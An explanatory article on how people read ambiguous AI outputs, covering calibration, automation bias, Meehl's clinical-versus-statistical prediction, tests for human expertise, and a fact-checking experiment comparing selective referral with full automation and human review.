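# Human judgement and the reading of ambiguous AI outputs

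## What counts as an ambiguous output and as a human advantage

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people to read medical scans, screen college applicants, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend and check whether statements are true. The output often settles the matter. When it does not, the case usually goes to a person, on the expectation that people judge unclear evidence better than software does. The evidence for this is mixed. People sometimes decide unclear cases more accurately than the AI would, but even experts sometimes accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice. How much a human reader adds depends on the case and on what the reader is compared with, so "ambiguous output" and "human advantage" need careful definitions.

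An *ambiguous output* is an AI result that does not settle the question by itself. It may be uncertain, conflict with another result, or depend on facts or values that nobody gave the system.

### Kinds of ambiguity

The simplest ambiguous output is a score near even odds. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI language model in mid-2024, estimate the probability that short factual statements were true. Some estimates were close to 0.5, which does not help a reader who must mark the statement true or false.

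Medicine has dealt with unclear test results for much longer and classifies them more finely. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* separates uninterpretable results (from a poor image, say) from intermediate ones, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. Some intermediate results are also indeterminate, meaning that they don't change the probability of disease. It is easy to misjudge which AI scores are indeterminate. In the database that Agarwal and colleagues used, 65.4% of the statements were true, so a score of 0.65 gave the reader almost no new information. A score of 0.5 was evidence against the statement, though not enough to decide whether it was true.

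A definite number can also be ambiguous. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission to a selective US university. The models used the same methods and the same information about applicants, learned from slightly different sets of past applications, and were about equally accurate overall. Yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different deciles, the ten bands that admissions officers saw. An officer who sees a 7 from one model cannot tell from it that the other might have given a 5.

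A ranked list of candidates openly leaves the choice to the reader. A doctor who describes a patient's chest pain to a chatbot might get back a clot in the lung, pneumonia and an inflamed heart lining, in that order. The ranking doesn't show how much likelier the clot is than the pneumonia, or whether the right answer is on the list at all. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that older instruments, such as laboratory analysers, supply data for the doctor to interpret, while current AI systems supply interpretations that enter the doctor's reasoning directly.

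Prose is harder still to interpret, because it seldom includes a measure of uncertainty. The phrase "may suggest early infection" fits a probability of 20% about as well as one of 70%, and text without hedges can also be wrong. For example, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), a commentary that takes much of its evidence from other branches of health care, reports that AI-written clinical notes often look professional but lack context. It also reports that note-drafting software produces omissions, misattributions and subtle inventions that a clinician has to correct.

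Finally, a result can be clear and still not settle the question. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a detector that reports "AI content: 87%" for a student's essay. The figure looks precise, but what it means for the student depends on how they wrote the essay, which the teacher usually cannot observe. A result can also leave a question of values open. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have accepted the scores and still had to decide how much a defendant's youth should reduce the sentence, which a forecast of reoffending does not determine.

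### Scores, thresholds and right answers

A score near 0.5 indicates roughly even odds only if it is a *calibrated score*, a probability that matches how often cases turn out positive. For example, about 70% of all cases scored 0.7 should turn out positive. Raw AI outputs may not be calibrated, but they are simple to correct when past cases with known answers exist. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. They divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false" to get a raw score. Then they sorted the raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

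A *decision threshold* turns a score into an action. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible should answer yes above 0.5 and no below it, which is the rule in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Other aims move the threshold. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat above 0.1, because at that point the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). This doctor's close calls are therefore scores near 0.1, such as 0.11, rather than scores near 0.5. Most research on unclear scores concerns accuracy and a threshold of 0.5, so "near 0.5" is a fair shorthand for "ambiguous" there.

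To count right answers, researchers need a *ground truth*, an independently established answer against which they score each judgement. It is often less reliable than the name suggests. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from a public database of statements that human annotators had labelled true or false. When the three economists checked 50 of the statements themselves, they disagreed with three labels and found too little information to judge three more. Such doubtful statements may well be more common among the unclear cases, which would make it harder to measure who reads those cases best, but a check of 50 is too small to show this. College admissions have no ground truth, so Lee and colleagues asked only whether a different score changes the decision, not whether the decision was correct.

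An *override* is a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended, whether or not the decision is correct. The person may have had *private information*, meaning anything relevant that the AI lacked, or may have been mistaken. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed a racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced, while judges in Kentucky widened one by overriding a recommended bail default more harshly for Black defendants.

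### Automation bias and under-reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Following a wrong output is a *commission error*, and overlooking a problem because the system raised no alert is an *omission error*. The idea grew out of studies in aviation and health care, and the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers both errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names the bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware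 of it.

A wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove automation bias, since the person might have erred anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which goes back to a review by Goddard and colleagues and counts only cases in which someone first judges correctly, then abandons that judgement after seeing a wrong output. To measure omission errors, a study needs a comparison group that works without the aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with computer alerts for prescribing mistakes, participants missed 28.7% more mistakes when the system failed to raise an alert than participants who had no alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. The benefit of such an aid therefore depends heavily on how often it is right, and an experiment in which it is wrong more often than in normal use will show mostly the harm.

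The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, which means giving an AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says possible causes include distrust after past errors and people's overestimation of their own abilities. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat over-reliance and under-reliance as two forms of trust that does not match the system's accuracy.

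Agarwal and colleagues found under-reliance among 1,501 ordinary US adults, not professional fact-checkers, who saw GPT-4o's calibrated score before they answered. These readers would have done better to follow the score whenever it was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. As an example of that overconfidence, 29% of the statements that readers rated as certainly false were true.

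### Three questions about a human advantage

A person's advantage over the AI can be measured on the ambiguous cases alone. In the fact-checking experiment, readers were right 62% of the time where GPT-4o's score was 0.5. This advantage is real, but the baseline is particularly low. When a score of 0.5 is calibrated, the AI's best guess is right half the time, so anyone who sensibly uses a little independent information will do better. These readers had a good deal of it because they could search the web, which the version of GPT-4o in the experiment could not do. Some studies cannot show whether people have this advantage because they leave out the unclear cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this restricts a study to an unrepresentative set of extremes, and recommends reporting positive, indeterminate and negative results separately.

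A separate question is whether a person who sees the AI's output beats the AI alone over all cases, including clear ones. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the pair beats the human alone, and synergy, also known as *complementarity*, when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In one experiment they reviewed, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73% and the two together with 69%, which is augmentation but not synergy. The researchers who ran that experiment also tested pictures of birds, and there the pair achieved synergy, scoring 90% against 81% for people and 73% for the AI.

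The fake-review pattern is more common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) using a largely automated method. On average, human-AI pairs beat humans alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the averages combine clear and ambiguous cases, so they do not contradict the 62% among the fact-checkers.

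Under *selective referral*, the AI decides the cases on which its score is far from the threshold, and people decide the rest. Computer scientists have studied the machine's side of this arrangement since 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). A designer sets a confidence cut-off, below which the model withholds its answer. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer errors among the released answers but sends more cases to people. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) says a model may withhold an answer because the right label is itself unclear for cases of that sort, or because the model saw few such cases in training. A person might have seen many of the cases that were rare in training, but an unclear label may be as unclear to the person as to the model. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the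 organisation's problem as automating as much as possible while meeting the quality standard of human experts.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 80 of 100 cases are clear and 20 are ambiguous. On the clear cases, the AI is right 95% of the time and a human 85%. On the ambiguous cases, the AI is right 50% of the time and the human 62%. When people review every case with the AI's output in front of them, their overrides lower accuracy on the clear cases from 95% to 90%, while they still get 62% of the ambiguous ones right.

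| Who decides | Right among 80 clear cases | Right among 20 ambiguous cases | Total right of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Human alone | 68 | 12.4 | 80.4 |
| Selective referral | 76 | 12.4 | 88.4 |
| Human reviews every case with the AI | 72 | 12.4 | 84.4 |

The human does better than the AI on the ambiguous cases, and referring only selected cases to the human works better than full automation. But a human who reviews every case with the AI's help does worse than the AI alone. That human still does better than one without the AI, so a study that compared only people with and without AI would report a success.

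For every 100 cases, human judgement adds 2.4 right answers by gaining 12 percentage points on the 20 ambiguous cases, but overrides lose 4 right answers by lowering accuracy 5 points on the 80 clear ones. Reviewing everything breaks even with the AI alone when reviewers' accuracy on the clear cases is 92%, three points below the AI's. This margin shrinks as ambiguous cases become rarer.

The example assumes that people stay 62% accurate when ambiguous cases are referred to them, but they may not. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians who learned that the AI had withheld its prediction made significantly more false negative errors. The gaps in accuracy between the approaches can also be narrower than in the invented example. From the first stage of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues predicted 75.1% accuracy for selective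 referral, 73.5% for human review of every case and 73.3% for the AI alone.

Research designs differ in which of these questions they can answer. In a planted-error experiment, researchers deliberately show people wrong advice. This measures how often people follow the wrong advice, but not how well they would do with a normal mix of right and wrong advice. A trial that compares total scores may not separate the ambiguous cases from the clear ones. Results that look contradictory can be answers to different questions, so it is safer to consider each kind of study separately.

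## Theory: when a person can know something the AI does not

Long before AI systems were in use, psychologists asked whether people could improve on a formula's predictions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as academic success or violence. In *clinical prediction*, a professional studies the case and forms a judgement. In *statistical prediction*, a formula combines a few recorded facts in the same way every time. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

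Later research mostly agreed. In a 1996 preface to his book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, Meehl cited a meta-analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinicians. (The rest include ties as well as wins for the formula.)

So extra information does not guarantee a human advantage, because people may use it badly. Meehl blamed clinicians' neglect of base rates, or how common an outcome is in general. Another cause is inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models contained only the clinicians' knowledge, but applied it the same way each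 time.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this fact outweighs everything it does include, so the person should drop the forecast.

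In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many "broken leg" exceptions, so their wrong departures outnumber the right ones. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and most unusual details don't change the outcome. The same problem arises when judges override risk scores. A real broken leg justifies an override, but a person's belief that they have found one is much weaker evidence that an override is justified.

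### Whether readers can learn when to trust themselves

Although Klein had studied experts with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict the outcome, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

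Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit seem to have met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers later identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army as a young man, he felt that he understood each one, and he kept that feeling even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. How sure a person feels is therefore a poor guide to whether they have the skill.

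Readers of AI outputs often don't meet one or both conditions, although this is an inference from Kahneman and Klein's argument, which they didn't test. The lack of feedback is the more obvious problem. *Expertise*, an online chapter on decision making, points out that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out, and that judges get no rapid feedback on parole decisions. A doctor who dismisses an AI warning and sends a patient home may hear nothing more unless the patient comes back.

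Readers also have to learn when the AI is wrong, which is a different skill from judging the case. They can learn this only if the AI's errors follow a pattern that lasts long enough, and a new version of the model may change that pattern. For example, an admissions officer who had learned the typical errors of one of Lee and colleagues' two models might misread the other.

Ambiguous outputs are a further reason to doubt regularity. If a well-trained model can only output 0.5 from the recorded facts, those facts may contain little more to learn, and a hunch based on the same facts deserves suspicion. A reader with other cues, such as how a sick infant looks, is in a much better position.

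### Why a second opinion matters most near even odds

Even a reader with real information should not always overrule the AI. How far her opinion should move the AI's score follows from *Bayes' rule*, which is easiest to state in odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a score of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The rule is:

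new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears when the statement is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader is right 62% of the time, like the fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues at a score of 0.5. If she is equally good on true and false statements, and her errors are independent of the AI's, she says "true" for 62% of true statements and 38% of false ones. Her "true" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63, so it multiplies the odds that the statement is true by that number. Her "false" divides the odds by the same number.

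| AI score | New probability if she says "true" | New probability if she says "false" | Accuracy of the AI alone | Best accuracy with her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 60% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 90% | 90% |

Her dissent moves a score of 0.6 to about 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5, so an override is justified. The same dissent moves a score of 0.9 only to about 0.85, so the best answer is still "true". For this reader, dissent changes the best answer only when the score is between 0.38 and 0.62. Within that range, the gain shrinks quickly, from 12 percentage points at a score of 0.5 to 2 points at 0.6. A different threshold would change the range.

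A broken leg is evidence with a very large likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the professor has a newly broken leg on 1 in 100 evenings when he stays at home and 1 in 10,000 evenings when he goes out. Learning that his leg is broken then divides the odds that he goes out by 100, so a forecast of 0.9 falls to about 0.08. A person who knows a fact like this should overrule even a very confident AI.

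A strong feeling is seldom enough evidence to override a confident AI score. Agarwal and colleagues' overconfident readers were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false. If about 65% of the rated statements were true, as in the whole database, such a rating divided the odds that a statement was true by about 4.6. That would lower an independent AI score of 0.9 only to about 0.66, so a reader who felt certain would still have been wrong to override it.

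### When the same blurred image defeats both

These calculations assume independence, meaning that among true statements the reader is as likely to be right when the AI's score is low as when it is high, and that the same holds among false statements. This assumption often fails, because what makes a case hard for the AI can also make it hard for the person.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 65% of sharp images and 50% of blurred ones, and a fifth of all images are blurred. Her overall accuracy is 62%, the same as the reader's above. But if the AI's unclear scores all come from the blurred images, her opinion on those cases is no better than chance. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a score of 0.6 stays at 0.6 whatever she says. Her overall accuracy doesn't show that the advantage has disappeared.

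How much a human reader can add depends on why the output is ambiguous. If the AI lacks a fact that the reader can find, for instance by searching the web, her advantage may be largest on the unclear cases. If the evidence that both of them rely on is poor, a second look at it adds little. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between, so the measured correlation between human and AI assessments matters a great deal for the value of referral.

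A reader can also lose her independence by looking at the score first. If she has shifted her opinion towards 0.6, her agreement partly reflects the AI's own estimate. Someone who then combines the two as separate evidence counts that estimate twice.

### Testing whether experts have extra information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that comparing experts' accuracy with an algorithm's cannot settle whether the experts have information the algorithm lacks. For example, an outcome might depend on two facts. The algorithm has only the first but uses it precisely, while the expert has both but uses them crudely and inconsistently. The expert may be less accurate overall and still hold information that no algorithm could extract from the first fact alone.

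Alur and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis. They write *X* for the inputs that an algorithm can use, *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing, then *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*. In other words, once the inputs are known, the expert's opinion is no further help in predicting the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
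2. Count the errors in the expert's actual judgements.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

If the expert relies only on the algorithm's inputs, swapping the expert's judgements between two cases with identical inputs should not systematically change the number of errors. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert must have told apart cases with identical inputs.

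The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system from 2000 that converts nine patient characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a whole number from 0 to 23. Its output is definite, and according to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

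On accuracy alone, the physicians looked no better than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right 60% of the time. The physicians caught 99% of the adverse outcomes and the rule caught 98%, so nearly all the wrong decisions under both were admissions of patients who had no adverse outcome.

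The swap test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, a swap changed the number of errors in only 44, because a swap matters only when the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome and sent the other home. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than one time in a thousand. The physicians may have known, for example, which patients took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves out this medication and the health record may omit it, but a physician can ask the patient.

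One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome. A patient in hospital has more opportunity to receive an urgent intervention, which counts as an adverse outcome, and this alone could make the admission look well judged. Two features of the data reduce this problem but do not remove it. Gastrointestinal specialists, not the emergency physicians, typically decided who needed an intervention, and the researchers could see which discharged patients returned. The evidence also came from few pairs, because with 86% of patients admitted, there were few decisions in which extra information could show.

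### Cases that no model in a class can tell apart

Exact matches soon become scarce. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. With X-rays there would be no exact matches. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. The class might be eight existing image classifiers, or every decision tree up to a certain depth.

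The definition uses *covariance*, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A group of cases *S* is *α-indistinguishable* for a class of models *F* if, for every model *f* in *F*,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

Here *α* is a small tolerance. The condition means that no model's predictions track the outcome by more than *α* within the group. The outcome can still be far from even odds. If 95% of a group have a disease, every model may confidently predict it for all of them, and the group is indistinguishable because no model can pick out the other 5%.

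The researchers divide all cases into such groups and calculate the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome, Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*), within each one. If it is well away from zero, the expert adds information that the models in the class don't supply. The researchers also prove that, within a group, a straight-line formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion has a mean squared error at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² lower than that of any model in the class, give or take 2*α*. Where the covariance is zero, the formula gives the expert's opinion no weight.

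They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, looking for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The class was eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition, and three radiologists read the X-rays with no other information. Over all 500 patients, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms answered "positive", so within this group they could not separate patients with atelectasis from those without it. The radiologists could to some extent, correctly clearing 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients without the condition, but they missed 16.0%, 27.4% and 6.6% of those with it.

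The 29.6% is the share of patients in a group where human readings added information, not the share whose diagnosis a radiologist would have corrected. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the algorithms' blanket "positive" was right 106 times. The same rates imply that the radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. The first radiologist's "negative" readings were right in 18 of 35 cases. Such a reading is informative, since it lowers the probability of disease from 72% to 49%, but it barely justifies an override if both kinds of error are equally bad. On the same assumption, a "negative" from the second radiologist, who was right in 20 of 49 such cases, does not justify one.

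The true answers in this study came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so any habits that radiologists share, including mistaken ones, would count in favour of the three human readers. The result also depends on the eight algorithms used, and a better one might separate some of the 148 patients by itself. The three readers saw only the X-ray, so here they added a different way of reading it rather than private information.

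These outputs were not openly uncertain either, since the algorithms were unanimous. A hospital that asked for a human opinion only when the algorithms disagreed would have referred none of these patients. Selective referral works best when the cases that look unclear are also the ones where people have something to add, which is not guaranteed.

The method also works with an infinite class of models and with non-experts. In another experiment, members of the public looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model that used 33 features of each photograph. Yet the human guesses predicted success among photographs that no decision tree of up to five levels could usefully separate using those features.

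### From information to better decisions

The 2024 analysis of the bleeding patients shows how little such information may improve predictions on average. Alur, Laine and colleagues divided the patients into seven groups that no decision tree of up to three levels could usefully split further. They found that physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but when they added the decisions to the statistical prediction and tested the combination on 724 other patients, the mean squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

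A selective policy looked more promising. It left decisions to physicians only in the group where they seemed to add the most, and automated the other 86%. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. However, it caught 97.4% of the adverse outcomes, below the 99% that guidelines call for. The researchers chose it as an illustration from 2,187 possible policies after seeing how they all performed on the same 724 patients, so some of its apparent success may be luck.

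A positive result on any of these tests is evidence that experts' judgements contain usable information that the chosen inputs or models do not provide. A negative result is weaker evidence that they contain no such information, because the sample may be too small or the experts may have had information that their yes-or-no decisions did not reveal.

Even a positive result does not show that experts would use the information well after seeing an AI output. The three radiologists formed their opinions without seeing the algorithms' predictions. If they had seen eight unanimous positive predictions, they might have abandoned some of the correct negatives that made their readings valuable. They might also have dismissed predictions that were correct.

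## Experiments that vary how certain the AI is

The most direct way to measure what people do with their own information after seeing an AI's estimate is to show them estimates across the full range, from near certainty to even odds, and record how often they are right at each level. Agarwal and colleagues did this in a fact-checking study, used the results to predict which division of labour between people and GPT-4o would work best, and then tested the predictions on new participants.

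### Human accuracy at each score

In July 2024, the participants in the first stage each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages. For each one, they saw GPT-4o's calibrated score and a link to a Google search, used a slider to estimate how likely the statement was to be true, and then learned the right answer. Each correct classification earned them 35 cents, and more accurate estimates also improved their chance of winning $20.

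From these 45,030 judgements, the researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated score of *x*. The natural comparison is with someone who simply follows the AI, and who is therefore right with probability

max{*x*, 1 − *x*}

so a score of 0.8 and a score of 0.2 both give 80% accuracy. If *V*(*x*) is higher than this, a person should decide. If it is lower, the AI should.

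At a score of 0.5, people led the AI by 62% to 50%. This lead shrank to zero at scores of about 0.33 and 0.69. Just outside that range, people did only slightly worse than the AI. At a score of 0.24, for example, *V* is 73%, while following the AI gives 76%. At 0.81, the figures are 79% and 81%.

A reader who weighed the evidence correctly would never fall below the AI's accuracy, because she could always copy its answer. The shortfall outside the band therefore means that people misused information they had in front of them. They also tried less hard when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. This reduced the quality of their own evidence only slightly, and mainly on statements that the AI rated as probably false. (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a stronger effect of this kind among recruiters.)

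### Five ways to divide the work

Making predictions from *V* requires assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how it is worded or which statements it is attached to. The accuracy of full automation is then the average of max{*x*, 1 − *x*} over all statements. If humans review every statement and see its score, accuracy is the average of *V*(*x*). For selective referral, it is the average of whichever of these two values is larger at each score.

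In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies, in random order.

| Policy | What readers saw | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective referral, with scores | The score of each referred statement (0.33 to 0.69) | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective referral, without scores | Only that 57% of the referred statements were true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
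| Human review of everything, with scores | The score of each statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Human review of everything, three-level signal | One of three averages: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Human review of everything, without scores | Only that 65% of all statements were true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Under the two referral policies, people judged only the referred statements, and the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the rest from its scores.

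Full automation would have been right 73.3% of the time. Selective referral with scores was 1.6 percentage points more accurate, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). Human review of every statement, even with the scores shown, was a point less accurate than the AI alone.

Without the AI's scores, these readers were not good fact-checkers. They were right 68.9% of the time, while answering "true" to everything would have been right about 65% of the time. They could still improve on the AI because they made largely different mistakes. The correlation between unaided human assessments and the AI's scores was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The participants' access to web search probably explains much of this difference.

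The extra accuracy takes human time. Selective referral with scores took about 20 seconds per statement, averaged over all statements including the automated ones, compared with 45 seconds when people reviewed everything. Selective referral took roughly 20 minutes of human time for each additional right answer beyond full automation. A newspaper might spend that long on a claim it is about to print, but a platform with millions of posts probably would not.

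Showing readers the uncertain scores raised accuracy by only 0.2 points over hiding them, a difference that Agarwal and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The gain was small because *V* is close to a straight line between 0.33 and 0.69. On a straight line, the average accuracy at two scores equals the accuracy at their average, so showing readers 0.45 for one statement and 0.65 for another does no better overall than showing them 0.55 for both. On the ambiguous statements, nearly all the benefit came from people's own checking.

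The scores helped more when people had to decide every case, adding 3.5 points. Even then, the three-level signal worked just as well as the exact number. Some real systems are similarly coarse, such as risk assessments that report only a broad risk level for defendants awaiting trial.

All five predictions fell within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest error was for people without scores, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. The assumption behind *V* is therefore not exactly true, but the error was too small to change which policies performed best.

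### What overconfidence cost the readers

People can wrongly override the AI either because they are overconfident in their own judgement or because they distrust the AI. To separate the two causes, the researchers used the judgements people made without scores to estimate how good those people's own evidence was. They then worked out how much weight people gave to that evidence and to the score when they had both.

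A simple version of this model is Bayes' rule with a weight, or exponent, on each source of evidence. If the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The participants gave the AI's score a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Suppose that half of all statements are true and the AI gives a statement a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. A reader then finds evidence that should halve those odds to 1.5 to 1, so the best answer is still "true". With the participants' weights, the odds become 3^0.8 / 2^1.6, or about 0.8, and she answers "false". Correcting only her overconfidence in her own evidence would raise the probability to 55% and restore the right answer, but correcting only her underweighting of the AI's score would leave it just below 50%.

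In the researchers' fuller model, correcting only overconfidence raises accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting only neglect of the AI raises it by 0.1. Perfect weighing of both would raise it by 2.2. The researchers did not pre-register this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, so the exact split is less reliable than the comparison of the five policies.

A designer might try to compensate by exaggerating the AI's scores, for instance by displaying 0.75 as 1. The researchers calculated that this would raise the accuracy of human review from 73.5% to 74.7% if readers took the scores at face value. Once readers learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration would have removed real information. A formula could instead combine each reader's estimate with the AI's score. That would reach 75.3% accuracy, hardly better than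 the 74.9% from selective referral, which does not require readers to report their estimates.

### A projection to GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-4o is now an old model, but *V* describes the readers, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with scores from a newer AI without running another experiment. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model in mid-2026, for the probability that each of 5,000 statements from the same database was true.

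| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with scores | Selective referral, with scores | Share referred to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

(The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the earlier predictions because they cover only these 5,000 statements.)

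People are still predicted to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on 13.9% of statements. But the researchers calculate that referring these statements to people would gain only 0.4 points over full automation, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. (The rounded figures in the table suggest 0.3 and 2.4.) The gain is smaller because far fewer statements would be referred, and the gain per referred statement is about 3 points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. Most of the statements referred with the newer model have scores near the edges of the band, where people and the AI are about equally accurate.

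The effect of reviewing every answer changes more. It made little difference to accuracy with GPT-4o, but would lower accuracy by 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, because a better AI gives more correct answers that readers can wrongly override.

Even the gain of 0.4 points may overstate how much human readers would help. The projection assumes that readers would do as well with an unclear score from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did with one from GPT-4o. But the newer model has already searched the web, so the statements it still scores as unclear are more likely to be those for which the web has no information or contradictory information. A person with the same search engine may do little better than chance on these statements, but the study did not test human readers on them.

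Faulty labels also make the results harder to interpret. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol contradicted the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is typical, the model's real error rate on these statements is closer to 5% than to 14%, though 20 cases allow only a rough estimate. Two other problems affect the model's scores in opposite directions. The model tended to state its probabilities in round numbers, which adds noise to the scores. It may also have found the database's answers online, although its many apparent errors suggest that it seldom did.

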